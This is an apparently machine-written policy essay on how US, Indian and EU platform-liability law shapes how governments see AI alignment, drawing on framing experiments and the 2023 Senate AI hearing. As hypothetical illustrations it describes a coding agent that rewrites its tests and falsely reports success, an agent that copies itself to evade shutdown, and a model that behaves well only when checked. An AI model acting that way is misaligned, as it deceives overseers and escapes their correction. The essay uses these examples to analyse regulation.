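# How Governments' Fights over Platform Regulation Shape Their View of AI Alignment

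## AI alignment and the three platform laws

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. Misalignment is the failure to do so. Governments took up alignment after about two decades of arguing over who should be legally responsible for what people post on services such as Facebook and YouTube. Legislatures had passed statutes on that question, courts had interpreted them, and a generation of officials had learned to think about technology companies through those laws.

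Such an official may take "alignment" to be about harmful posts or about what a machine is disposed to do, and the two readings point towards different rules. An official thinking of posts will want to know how fast a company removes a bad item after a complaint, while one thinking of the machine will want to know how the company tested the system before anyone used it and whether its staff can stop it. Both concerns are reasonable, and addressing the first is enough for some AI problems. To see which ones, it helps to separate four things that policy discussions of AI tend to conflate.

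### Four ways for an AI system to go wrong

Harmful output is the most familiar problem. For example, a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe for a small child, and the chatbot gives a dose that would poison the child. The parent did nothing wrong and nobody wanted this result, but the text itself is dangerous.

When a user misuses a model, the output can look much like that of a misaligned model, but the user is to blame. If a fraudster asks a model for a letter that seems to come from a bank, gets a convincing one, and sends it to ten thousand pensioners, the model has done exactly what its user asked.

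A model can also act against instructions. The clearest cases involve agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code or using websites. Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent to fix a faulty program without changing its tests. The agent rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes, then reports that it has fixed the fault. A reviewer checking the agent's code for unlawful or offensive material would find nothing to remove.

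Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent with access to a company's servers might start copies of itself on machines the company does not own. If the staff shut down one copy, the others would keep running. After a poisonous answer or a fraudulent letter, the developer can still retrain the model or switch it off, but it could no longer rely on either remedy in this case.

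The agent that rewrote the tests is clearly misaligned, and an agent that resists shutdown is a more serious case. The wrong dose may not be misalignment, since a model can pursue exactly what its developer intended and still have its facts wrong. The fraudster's letter is harder to classify because the definition mentions both developers and users, who want different things here. The phrase "within acceptable limits" resolves this. If the developer ruled out help with fraud and the model helps anyway, the model is misaligned.

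That phrase also brings in politics, because somebody has to choose the limits. An argument about which requests a chatbot should refuse closely resembles an argument about which posts a website should remove, so an official who comes to alignment from platform regulation will recognise this half of the definition at once. The other half, whether the system is pursuing what anyone intended, has no obvious counterpart in a dispute about posts.

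### How developers shape what a model does

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is first trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text. At that stage it will continue a recipe or a racist tirade equally well. Developers then train it further. In one common method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second program learns from many such marks to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it produces answers with higher predicted scores. Because human readers are slow and expensive, developers also have AI models compare answers, often against a written list of principles.

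Developers also write rules about what the model should refuse, whose instructions take priority when a business customer and an individual user disagree, and how to handle requests that may or may not be innocent. They use these rules in training, and may also give the model instructions at the start of a conversation. The last step is an output filter, a separate program that checks the model's draft answer, and sometimes the user's request, and blocks anything in a forbidden category.

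Much of this resembles content moderation on social networks. Content moderation means deciding which material a service removes, labels, demotes or leaves up. It also relies on written rules, reviewers who apply them to examples, and automated classifiers for the volume that reviewers cannot handle. An output filter does essentially the same job, giving a verdict on each item. The legal definition complicates the comparison, however. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's main law on online services, defines content moderation as covering material "provided by recipients of the service", meaning its users, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system.

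A moderator judges a finished item to decide what happens to it. In training, a person who compares two chatbot answers also judges finished items, but the comparison is useful only because it changes the system, and with it many later answers that no reviewer will read. The developer is trying to instil a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, but has only samples of behaviour to work with.

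Samples of a model's output can mislead reviewers. If reviewers reward answers that look right, the developer may end up with a model that gives answers that look right, whether or not they are. This could explain the coding agent's behavior, since its training rewarded passing tests and rewriting a test is one way to pass it. Worse, a system might behave well when its situation resembles a check and badly otherwise, so even strict inspection of each output during the check would find nothing wrong. Moderators do not have this problem with posts, because a deleted post has no tendency to do anything.

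This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because platforms also contain systems with dispositions of their own. If a ranking program keeps pushing enraging videos to the top of people's feeds, deleting videos won't fix the problem. EU lawmakers wrote rules to address this, while US lawmakers had been thinking about message boards when they wrote theirs a quarter of a century earlier.

### Section 230 and the Prodigy case

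An intermediary is a service that stores or passes on material supplied by others, and intermediary liability is the set of rules on when it is legally responsible for that material. A safe harbour protects the service from this liability, often on condition that it meets certain duties. The US safe harbour is the most generous of the three compared here, and it began with two libel suits.

*Section 230* (2024), a report by lawyers at the Congressional Research Service, describes how American courts applied defamation law to early online services. A newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had written it, while a library or newsstand is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. In 1991 a federal trial court decided that CompuServe, an early online service, resembled a newsstand. Four years later a New York trial court decided that Prodigy, a competitor of CompuServe,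 resembled a newspaper.

Prodigy, by contrast, moderated its message boards, using screening software and "Board Leaders" who removed posts that broke its guidelines. Prodigy pointed out that it could not read every message before it appeared. The court held that deleting posts for offensiveness or bad taste was editorial control, and that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to exercise it had exposed the company to greater liability. Under that reasoning, a company's safest course was to leave everything up.

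Representative Christopher Cox called this result "backward". He and Ron Wyden, then also in the House, offered an amendment that became Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Cox said the amendment would shield "computer Good Samaritans" who screened out offensive material for their customers, and would establish that the federal government did not wish to regulate content on the internet. The second purpose remains in the statute's policy statement, in the United States Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, where Congress endorsed an internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

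Section 230 protects online services mainly through two provisions. Under Section 230(c)(1), nobody may treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Section 230(c)(2) protects a service that restricts access, in good faith, to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even where the Constitution protects that material. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have applied (c)(1) to material a service removes as well as to material it leaves up. This matters in practice because (c)(1) does not require good faith.

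Courts soon extended the protection well beyond cases like Prodigy's. An unknown America Online user advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the home phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received threats and complained to the company, which took the advertisement down, but a similar one replaced it. He sued, arguing that once America Online knew about the advertisements, it had the same legal duties as a newsstand. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, reading Section 230 to bar suits over a publisher's traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter something.

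The law professor Eric Goldman explains in *The United States' Approach to "Platform" Regulation* that a service doesn't have to do anything to qualify for the immunity. It keeps the immunity whether it moderates heavily or not at all, and even if it knows about the offending post, so it can ignore a takedown notice without legal consequence under Section 230(c)(1). Goldman, who defends the law, writes that no other country has adopted a rule like it.

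Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or federal copyright claims, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain sex-trafficking cases. More important for AI, it protects companies only for material that other people provide. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing a piece of information counts as its provider, so Matt Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, expected courts to deny the immunity to companies whose chatbots draft the text.

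By the early 2020s, politicians of both parties wanted to change Section 230, for opposite reasons. Goldman writes that Democrats want services to remove more content and Republicans want them to publish more, while admitting that this is an oversimplification. Bills in Congress divided the same way, with some narrowing services' protection for hosting content and others narrowing their protection for removing it. Some of this anger was misdirected, because repealing Section 230 would not make an offensive post unlawful if the First Amendment protects it.

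### Section 79 and India's IT Rules

India's safe harbour is conditional, and the central government can add conditions. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000, listed in the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) legislation database as *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* (2000), protects an intermediary from liability for third-party information that it hosts or makes available. To qualify, the intermediary must either merely provide access to a communication system or not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents. In both cases it must also observe "due diligence" and follow any guidelines that the central government prescribes.

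An intermediary loses the protection if it conspires in, aids or induces the unlawful act. It can also lose the protection if it actually knows, or a valid government notice tells it, that material on its systems is being used to commit an unlawful act, and it fails to remove or disable that material "expeditiously". Under the American rule, by contrast, a service that ignores a takedown notice keeps its immunity from suits over the post.

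The clause about guidelines lets the executive change the conditions for immunity without asking Parliament for a new Act. In February 2021 the government set out much fuller conditions in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules. According to the law firm Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), the rules required intermediaries to publish terms of use, send users a notice every year, act on court orders and government notices within 36 hours, and act on complaints about such things as nudity and impersonation within 24 hours. An amendment in February 2026 cut the 36-hour deadline to three hours and added duties for realistic AI-made audio and video.

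A company that fails to comply can lose its safe harbour and face fines and possibly criminal charges. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India have heavier duties. That threshold is well under one per cent of the country's population of about 1.4 billion, so the heavier duties also apply to services that reach a far smaller share of the country than the large platforms that dominate the public debate.

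India's fight was about the state's control over the companies. *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules* (2021), an announcement from the government's Press Information Bureau, presented the rules as a response to "growing concerns around lack of transparency, accountability and rights of users". It also promised to remove "any misapprehension about curbing creativity and freedom of speech", so officials evidently expected to be accused of censorship. The accusation has some merit, because a company that risks prosecution for leaving a post up, and much less for taking it down, has good reason to remove whatever the government dislikes.

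### The Digital Services Act

The EU's law is the newest of the three and by far the longest. It has two layers, and the lower one resembles India's law. It exempts intermediaries from liability for users' information, with separate conditions for services that only transmit it, services that store temporary copies to speed up transmission, and hosting services, which store it at a user's request. Social networks are hosting services, so they are not liable for illegal content that they don't know about or that they remove promptly after learning of it.

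Article 7 addresses the problem Prodigy faced by ensuring that a company does not lose its exemption merely because it looks for illegal material in good faith. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store or send. The Act leaves the meaning of "illegal" to other European and national laws, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its published answers about the Act. According to the European Parliament's summary, the governing principle is that whatever is illegal offline should be illegal online.

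The upper layer has no equivalent in Section 230. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces the definition of a search engine, which includes services that return results "in any format". That wording is broad enough to raise the question of whether ChatGPT is a search engine.

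A designated company must assess the systemic risks that its service creates. Systemic risk, in EU law, is a large-scale risk to society, and Article 34 of the Act lists the kinds that count:

- the spread of illegal content;
- damage to fundamental rights, including free expression, privacy and the rights of the child;
- damage to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

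The company must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It must consider its ranking and recommendation systems as well as its moderation. Then it must reduce the risks it has found. Article 35 suggests ways to do this, such as redesigning the interface, testing and adapting algorithms, and marking deepfakes clearly. An independent auditor checks compliance every year at the company's expense. If a serious threat to public security or public health arises, the Commission can require the company to assess and limit its contribution to the threat.

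Platforms that neglect these duties can be fined up to 6% of their global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025). The Commission alone enforces the systemic-risk duties, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* points out, while national authorities supervise smaller platforms. The liability exemptions don't depend on a good risk assessment, so a platform that writes a poor one may pay a heavy fine but still keep its protection from liability for users' posts. In India, a platform that fails to meet its due diligence duties risks losing that protection.

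The political fight over the Act was partly about who in Europe should make the rules. According to its preamble, member states were introducing or considering their own laws on illegal content and disinformation, and the differences were splitting the single market. The fight was also about how far the rules should go beyond illegal content, since disinformation is often lawful and the preamble includes a commitment to protect free expression. The compromise was procedural. The Act makes the largest companies account for the damage their services may do, but does not itself outlaw false statements.

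| Law | Who is protected | On what condition | What is lost on breach | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | Providers and users of interactive computer services | Somebody else provided the material; under (c)(2), the service restricted it in good faith | The immunity does not apply, and the claim goes ahead on its merits | Courts, when a defendant raises the defence |
| Section 79 and the 2021 IT Rules (India) | Intermediaries that host or pass on third-party information | A limited role, due diligence, and removal on order (within 3 hours since February 2026, before that 36) | The safe harbour; fines and criminal charges may follow | The central government, through rules and notices, and the courts |
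| Digital Services Act, liability exemptions (EU) | Transmission, caching and hosting services | For hosting: no knowledge of the illegal content, or prompt removal on learning of it | The exemption for the content in question | National courts and authorities |
| Digital Services Act, added duties (EU) | No extra protection; the duties bind designated services with 45 million or more EU users | Yearly risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, independent audit | Up to 6% of global annual turnover; the exemptions remain | The European Commission |

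All three safe harbours assume a person who supplies an item and a company that carries it. Misuse by a user fits this pattern best because the wrongdoer is outside the company, although the company's own model wrote the fraudster's letter. The poisonous dose involves no outside wrongdoer, only a bad text and the company whose product generated it. The coding agent that rewrote its tests does not fit the pattern, because nobody posted anything and there is nothing to take down. A takedown order would also do little about an agent that its own developer cannot stop. Article 34 is the closest to a rule about dispositions, since it directs companies to the "design or functioning" of their services and to their algorithms. But it binds only services that the Commission has designated based on their public audience, and a model can rewrite tests or evade shutdown while it is still in a laboratory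 and has no audience.

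## How an earlier policy fight can shape the reading of a new technology

The idea that governments see AI alignment through their platform fights is a causal claim. It implies that if officials in Washington, New Delhi and Brussels had never fought over online posts, they would now understand alignment differently and would probably write different rules. This section uses "platform frame" for the suspected habit of treating an AI problem as a problem of online content and of who answers for it. A minister mentioning Facebook in a speech about AI doesn't prove much, since the mention may be incidental. The causal claim also needs an explanation of how the earlier fights influenced decisions about AI. There are at least five routes: analogy, legal category, institution, instrument and political memory.

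### Analogy

An official who faces an unfamiliar problem often starts from a familiar one and carries over its assumptions. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) quote the communication scholar Robert Entman, who defined framing as making some aspects of a thing more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. For example, an official might think of a chatbot that gives poisonous medical advice as a website that hosts such advice. The problem is then the text, the cause is lax moderation, and the company is at fault for leaving the text up. The remedy is removal, which the official can choose without asking how training produced the answer.

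In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of metaphors for AI, Matthijs Maas describes how such comparisons affect a technology at five stages. First, they affect what engineers and investors choose to build. Maas cites the argument that the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. Comparisons then influence which academic fields study a technology's effects, and which of those effects reach the regulatory agenda. While officials draft a policy, a comparison makes some remedies look natural, as when people discussing nanotechnology thought of asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Finally, judges and legislators use comparisons to decide which existing rules apply.

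A comparison with social media could matter at each of these stages. Developers would put money into output filters, and specialists in online speech would do much of the research. Ministers would hear about visible bad outputs before hidden faults. Drafters would think first of removal and labelling, and judges would ask who published the words. By then the people involved may no longer notice that they are using a comparison. Maas calls a metaphor this deeply embedded in policy "foundational".

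### Legal category

Lawyers have a narrower reason to rely on an old case. To sue or prosecute, they must fit the facts to an existing law, and that law's categories determine which facts matter. In Maas's example, if American judges treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its owner may get some protection from Section 230, even when the chatbot links to inaccurate information. If they decide that it composes something new, the owner may be liable for the output, as Perault expected. Lawyers on both sides then argue about who wrote the words, and while that argument lasts nobody needs to ask whether the developer could predict or control what the model would do.

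An earlier policy fight can shape how governments treat a new technology even if nobody believes the analogy between the old technology and the new one. A regulator may know that a chatbot is not a message board and still argue that it is one, because only the message-board statute carries a fine. Companies also care about these labels. Maas notes that social media firms have resisted being called "media companies" and preferred "technology companies", since the label can determine which rules they face.

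### Institution and instrument

For more than a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this description expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Once a government has assigned a problem to an organisation, the original metaphor hardly matters, because the staff will handle the problem using the methods they already know.

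The same could happen with AI if a government makes the ministry that policed platforms responsible for it. The ministry's lawyers can draft takedown notices, and its analysts can interpret a company's figures on removed posts. They will ask AI developers for similar figures. People from a nuclear regulator would be more likely to ask who can shut the system down and how often anyone has practised doing so.

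People also apply existing policy instruments to new problems. In 2023 Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, proposed that governments use the Christchurch Call as a model for AI. The Call brought governments, companies and civil society together to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. In 2022 some researchers asked for legal protection for outsiders who investigate social media companies, and in 2024 others asked for the same protection for outsiders who test generative AI. This second case shows that borrowing is not always a mistake, because an outside tester with legal protection can look for deceptive behaviour in a model as easily as for hateful text.

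In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson explains why such arrangements last. An institution is expensive to set up. People then get better at working with it, others arrange their own affairs around it, and everyone comes to expect it to stay. Changing course therefore gets harder the longer a government waits, which is what Pierson means by path dependence. Platform law seems to fit this pattern. Companies have hired compliance staff, auditors have customers to keep, and officials know the forms. A new rule designed for AI would have to be enough of an improvement on the old one to justify switching. Governments do sometimes switch, so path dependence is a reason to expect them to borrow from platform law, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

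### Political memory

In 2015, 74% of American Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2018, 64% of Republicans believed that social media platforms favoured liberal views over conservative ones. Michael Frank reports these figures in *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (2023), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Frank expected the unresolved disputes over speech to carry over to AI, and thought content regulation was likely to "shatter any bipartisan consensus on AI policy".

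Legislators may regret how they handled platforms, as did the US senators who said at AI hearings in 2023 that Congress had acted too late on social media, or they may resent what the platforms removed. Either feeling can affect AI policy without suggesting a particular remedy. A legislator who regrets waiting may want to act early on everything, including testing models before release, for which Section 230 offers no precedent. One who resents past moderation may distrust anyone who decides what a model should refuse to say, even when the refusals concern weapons. Regret about platforms could therefore lead to rules that look nothing like platform law, and a researcher who searched only for borrowed legal text would miss the connection.

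### How far a frame can move people

Psychologists have come closest to testing the analogy route, though on a different subject. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. A later phrase continued the metaphor, and the crime statistics were identical in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast favoured enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest favoured social reform. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most.

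Another of their experiments is more relevant to officials, who exercise much of their power by choosing what to investigate. Participants chose one issue to investigate before advising the city, and 40% of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. In a separate experiment, the metaphor had no detectable effect when it came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor organises the information that people read after it. If so, it matters that governments dealt with platforms before advanced AI. But each of these two experiments had fewer than 200 participants, which is weak evidence for a claim about order.

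Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, soon disputed the basic effect. They ran four experiments, adding a version of the report that simply called crime a "problem", and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them, including the largest, which had 1,026 participants. In the two experiments that recorded people's views beforehand, participants favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever word the text used.

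Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the disagreement depended on how one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch schemes, was coded. People had rated these schemes as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. When the schemes were coded as enforcement, the pooled data from the two laboratories showed virus readers favouring enforcement more than beast readers did. When they were coded as reform, the expected effect returned, with 34.0% of beast readers favouring enforcement against 29.6% of virus readers. This result is fragile because its direction depends on the coding of a single answer. Their better evidence is a new experiment with 521 people and only two options, in which 61.0% of beast readers preferred more street patrols to education reform, against 53.4% of virus readers.

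In the same experiment, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the metaphors. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that the metaphor made more difference than party. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found the metaphor effect among 115 people when it counted only answers that clearly favoured one approach. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the study also counted mixed answers, as the original study had.

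*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants and found that metaphorical frames shift political beliefs and attitudes. The shift was larger when the metaphor was in the logic of a message than when it was in particular words. For example, a journalist can treat an election as a race by focusing on who is ahead, without using any racing terms. The platform frame would mostly work the same way. An official who asks how quickly a developer removes bad answers is treating a chatbot as a platform, even without using the word.

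So framing probably has a modest influence on people. These experiments mostly measured responses to a short text, whereas an official has advisers, lobbyists and a party, and hears several comparisons at once. That could weaken a frame, or entrench it if everyone involved learned policymaking during the same fight. The experiments don't show which. They also don't cover the other routes, such as statutes and ministry habits, which can constrain even an official unaffected by metaphors.

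### Appel's comparison of generative AI and social media

An influential analogy may still be a good one. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials who rely on a precedent to list how it resembles the present case and how it differs. One of their cautionary examples was the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials had the 1918 pandemic in mind and vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

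Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, made such a list for AI. Starting from a scheme that Herbert Clark had devised for face-to-face conversation, she compared generative AI with social media on 21 features. The two match on 12. Both record what users do, learn their preferences, carry material on any subject, conceal how their algorithms reach decisions, and moderate content. They differ on the other nine, of which these bear most on regulation:

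| Feature | Generative AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user talks to | The system itself | Other users |
| Amount of content | Usually one answer per request | An endless feed |
| Purpose | Many, including programming | Mainly social communication |
| When moderation happens | Mostly before the user sees anything | Mostly after a post appears |
| Whether users notice it | Often not | Often, as when a post disappears |

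Appel concedes further differences between AI and social media. Leading AI companies have relied more on subscriptions than on advertising, some people think AI could do far more damage, and a system that gives varying answers is harder to audit. She still finds the analogy useful because both kinds of company have to moderate content and face public anger when they do. When Google's Gemini model produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, critics accused the company of anti-conservative bias, almost a decade after Facebook first faced such accusations. Appel recommends that AI developers borrow from what social media companies tried, including oversight boards, access for outside researchers, and teams for election integrity and young people's wellbeing. She discloses two research collaborations with Meta. Several of her examples are Meta's practices, though she also reports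 criticism of them.

Her central inference is that, for a regulator's purposes, most of these differences are of degree rather than kind. This seems right for some rows. One answer at a time and an endless feed differ in how much content they deliver, and a regulator worried about teenagers' screen time could cover both with variations on one rule. The inference is harder to accept for the first row, because a company whose own system produces the text may have no third party to name as the source, and whether someone else provided the information is a yes-or-no question under Section 230.

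The count of 12 against nine also proves less than it appears to. Several of the shared features, such as physical distance between the parties and near-instant response, are equally true of the telephone. More important, Appel confines her paper to content moderation and treats both technologies as media for creating and distributing content. None of her 21 features covers whether a system can take actions, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. The coding agent that rewrote its tests and then reported success would therefore score much like any other chatbot. These omissions are reasonable in a paper about content, and some of its recommendations, such as researcher access, would also help with hidden behaviour. But citing the comparison to show that alignment as a whole resembles platform regulation goes further than Appel did.

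### Three rival explanations

Officials might use platform-style rules for AI even if the platform frame did not influence them, possibly because regulators use whatever law is in force. CSIS describes American regulators in 2023 stretching existing powers to cover AI without waiting for Congress. Sorelle Friedler and Marc Aidinoff, both former staff of the White House science office, encourage this practice in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Analogies for AI policymaking*, arguing that questions about AI fall within existing fields such as labour rights, discrimination and consumer protection. Maas adds that extending an old law often takes less work than writing a new one, and spares legislators from reopening a hard-won compromise. On this view, an official will use a consumer statute as readily as a platform law.

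Another possibility is that the problems are alike. When people use a chatbot to make fake sexual images and post them on a social network, a rule about removing images addresses part of the harm. An official could think of such a rule without being influenced by past fights. Appel's argument, if correct, supports this explanation at least for content.

Other histories may matter more than the fights over platforms. Maas's review lists 55 analogies for AI, from electricity to nuclear weapons, and none of them is a social network. The nearest is a "misinformation amplifier". The list is not exhaustive, but one would expect it to include social networks if that comparison dominated thinking about AI. Proposals for international bodies have drawn on the International Atomic Energy Agency and on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Treating AI as a product leads towards safety law, although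 Maas warns that this approach can neglect risks that arise during development. CSIS recommends aviation as a precedent for reporting AI incidents, because airlines and manufacturers share anonymous reports through an independent body. Friedler and Aidinoff compare AI with redlining, the denial of services such as mortgages on racial lines, and with a factory that consumes labour, water and power. Governments have also applied export controls and other security rules to AI, and these owe little to disputes with platforms such as Facebook.

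### Evidence that would tell them apart

The explanations make different predictions about what officials will do, especially when an AI problem involves no harmful content.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform frame | Officials propose takedown, labelling or immunity rules even for agents and unreleased models | Officials with long platform experience choose other remedies once the problem is not about content |
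| Whatever law is in force | Enforcers use platform, consumer or product law, whichever is handiest | Legislators who are free to write a new law copy platform rules into it |
| Real likeness | Officials use platform-style rules for posts and images and drop them for agents; countries respond alike to the same harm | Countries treat the same harm differently, along the lines of their earlier fights |
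| Other histories | Officials turn to licences, inspections, export controls or incident reports | Such tools appear rarely, or only after platform-style rules have failed |

Comparing countries gives limited evidence of a frame. India, the EU and the United States had different platform fights, but they also ended up with different statutes, so a difference in how they treat the same chatbot could come from the law in force as easily as from a frame. New bills are more informative than enforcement because legislators, unlike prosecutors, don't have to work within existing statutes, which makes platform ideas in a new bill harder to explain as convenience. Even then, the drafter may have copied a clause to save time, which is the instrument route and is little evidence of how anybody understands alignment.

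Speeches can overstate the influence of an earlier policy fight. A senator may choose a policy for other reasons and then mention social media because voters recognise the story. Early drafts and internal papers would help show whether the comparison changed a decision, as would other signs of its influence, such as a committee being led by it to call content moderators as witnesses but no engineers who test agents. Where only the public record survives, the wording of the rules is stronger evidence than speeches that policymakers borrowed from platform regulation, though speeches better show that they remembered the fight over it.

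More than one of these explanations can be true. A government might apply platform law to image generators because the harms resemble those on platforms, and security law to the most capable models because its defence officials think in terms of security. The test would then be who handles the cases in between, such as a chatbot that misleads its user or an agent that posts on a social network, and which questions they ask first.

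## Regret over social media: the US Congress, Section 230 and liability for chatbots

On 16 May 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, opened a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI with a short statement about the harm that follows when technology outpaces regulation. He then disclosed that ChatGPT had written the statement and that software trained on his floor speeches had read it in an imitation of his voice. The hearing, which *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records in full, took place less than six months after ChatGPT's release. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer; and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry. The senators had no AI statute to apply, and several admitted that they were still working out what the technology could do, so the hearing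 is a good place to look for the influence of political memory.

### From failure to liability

Blumenthal said Congress had faced "the same choice" with social media and "failed to seize that moment". As a result, he argued, predators and toxic content had endangered children, and Congress now had to act on AI before the threats became real. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and he wanted to ban some uses outright. He turned to liability last, citing Section 230 as a past mistake. He said that making companies responsible for the consequences of their decisions "can be the most powerful tool of all".

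This argument conflates regret that Congress acted too late on social media with regret that it gave internet companies immunity. Congress granted that immunity through Section 230 in 1996, years before Facebook existed. Section 230 is an example of legislating early and disliking the result, so it hardly supports a general case for speed. A senator who wants to avoid both mistakes has to act early and also predict the law's effects correctly.

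Blumenthal's colleagues shared at least one of the regrets. Dick Durbin of Illinois recalled that the government had been inclined to "get out of the way" of online platforms, and said he was not sure he was happy with the outcome. Chris Coons of Delaware said that Congress had "demonstrably failed" to regulate social media and could not afford to be as late with AI. Alex Padilla of California said that social media companies had spent too little on moderation in languages other than English, and worried that AI developers might do the same. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, described a mother who tells a company three times that bullies are using its app against her child. She gets no reply, the child kills herself, and Section 230 prevents the mother from suing. Graham asked the witnesses whether they agreed that nobody wanted to do that again.

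Regret over social media gave these senators a reason to act, but their remedies varied much more than their regrets and drew on the regulation of other industries. Graham proposed an agency to license AI tools, modelled on the one that licenses nuclear power plants. Cory Booker of New Jersey compared AI to the car, which several federal agencies regulate, and Peter Welch of Vermont pointed to the commissions that Congress had created for railways and Wall Street.

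Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was the exception. He distrusted agencies because the industries they supervise tend to capture them. He asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" and proposed a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. His examples were people who had received medical or election misinformation, so he was thinking of harm done by content. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law offers little protection against mass-produced misinformation.

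### Altman's objection, and the questions about alignment

Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Bloomington. The draft directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, an address the model had made up. Altman granted that it was "tempting to use the frame of social media" but insisted that "this is not social media". He explained that a person who uses ChatGPT to write something can check and change it before anyone else sees it. The tweet would still need a social network to reach voters. When Graham asked whether OpenAI claimed Section 230 protection, Altman said he did not think the law was even the right framework.

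OpenAI had an obvious interest in distancing itself from an industry that the senators had spent the morning criticising. But Altman was also declining a legal defence worth a lot of money, even if an answer at a hearing doesn't bind the company in court. His distinction was also about how content spreads. The safeguards he then listed for Klobuchar were all familiar from content moderation: refusals, written policies and monitoring for users who generate tweets in bulk.

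Alignment did come up when Coons asked whether giving a model principles to guide its decisions, an approach called constitutional AI, would be more effective than training it against each kind of harmful content. This was a good question about a model's disposition. Altman spent most of his answer on why OpenAI releases its models gradually. When Coons pressed him, he said that giving models values at the outset was extremely important and that several methods could do it. Later he told John Kennedy of Louisiana that the government should test whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". Kennedy asked for the details in writing, then asked whether Altman would like to run the agency and how much money he made.

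Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs until Marcus pointed out that he had not said what his worst fear was. Blumenthal had replaced loss of control with a more familiar concern, but the fight over platforms cannot explain why that concern was unemployment.

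### Leach's study of six hearings

One hearing may be unrepresentative. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped statements into broad themes. Three understandings of AI dominated: that it will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it advance American values against China's. She argues that industry witnesses introduced each idea and senators adopted it, sometimes dropping the qualifications. For example, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

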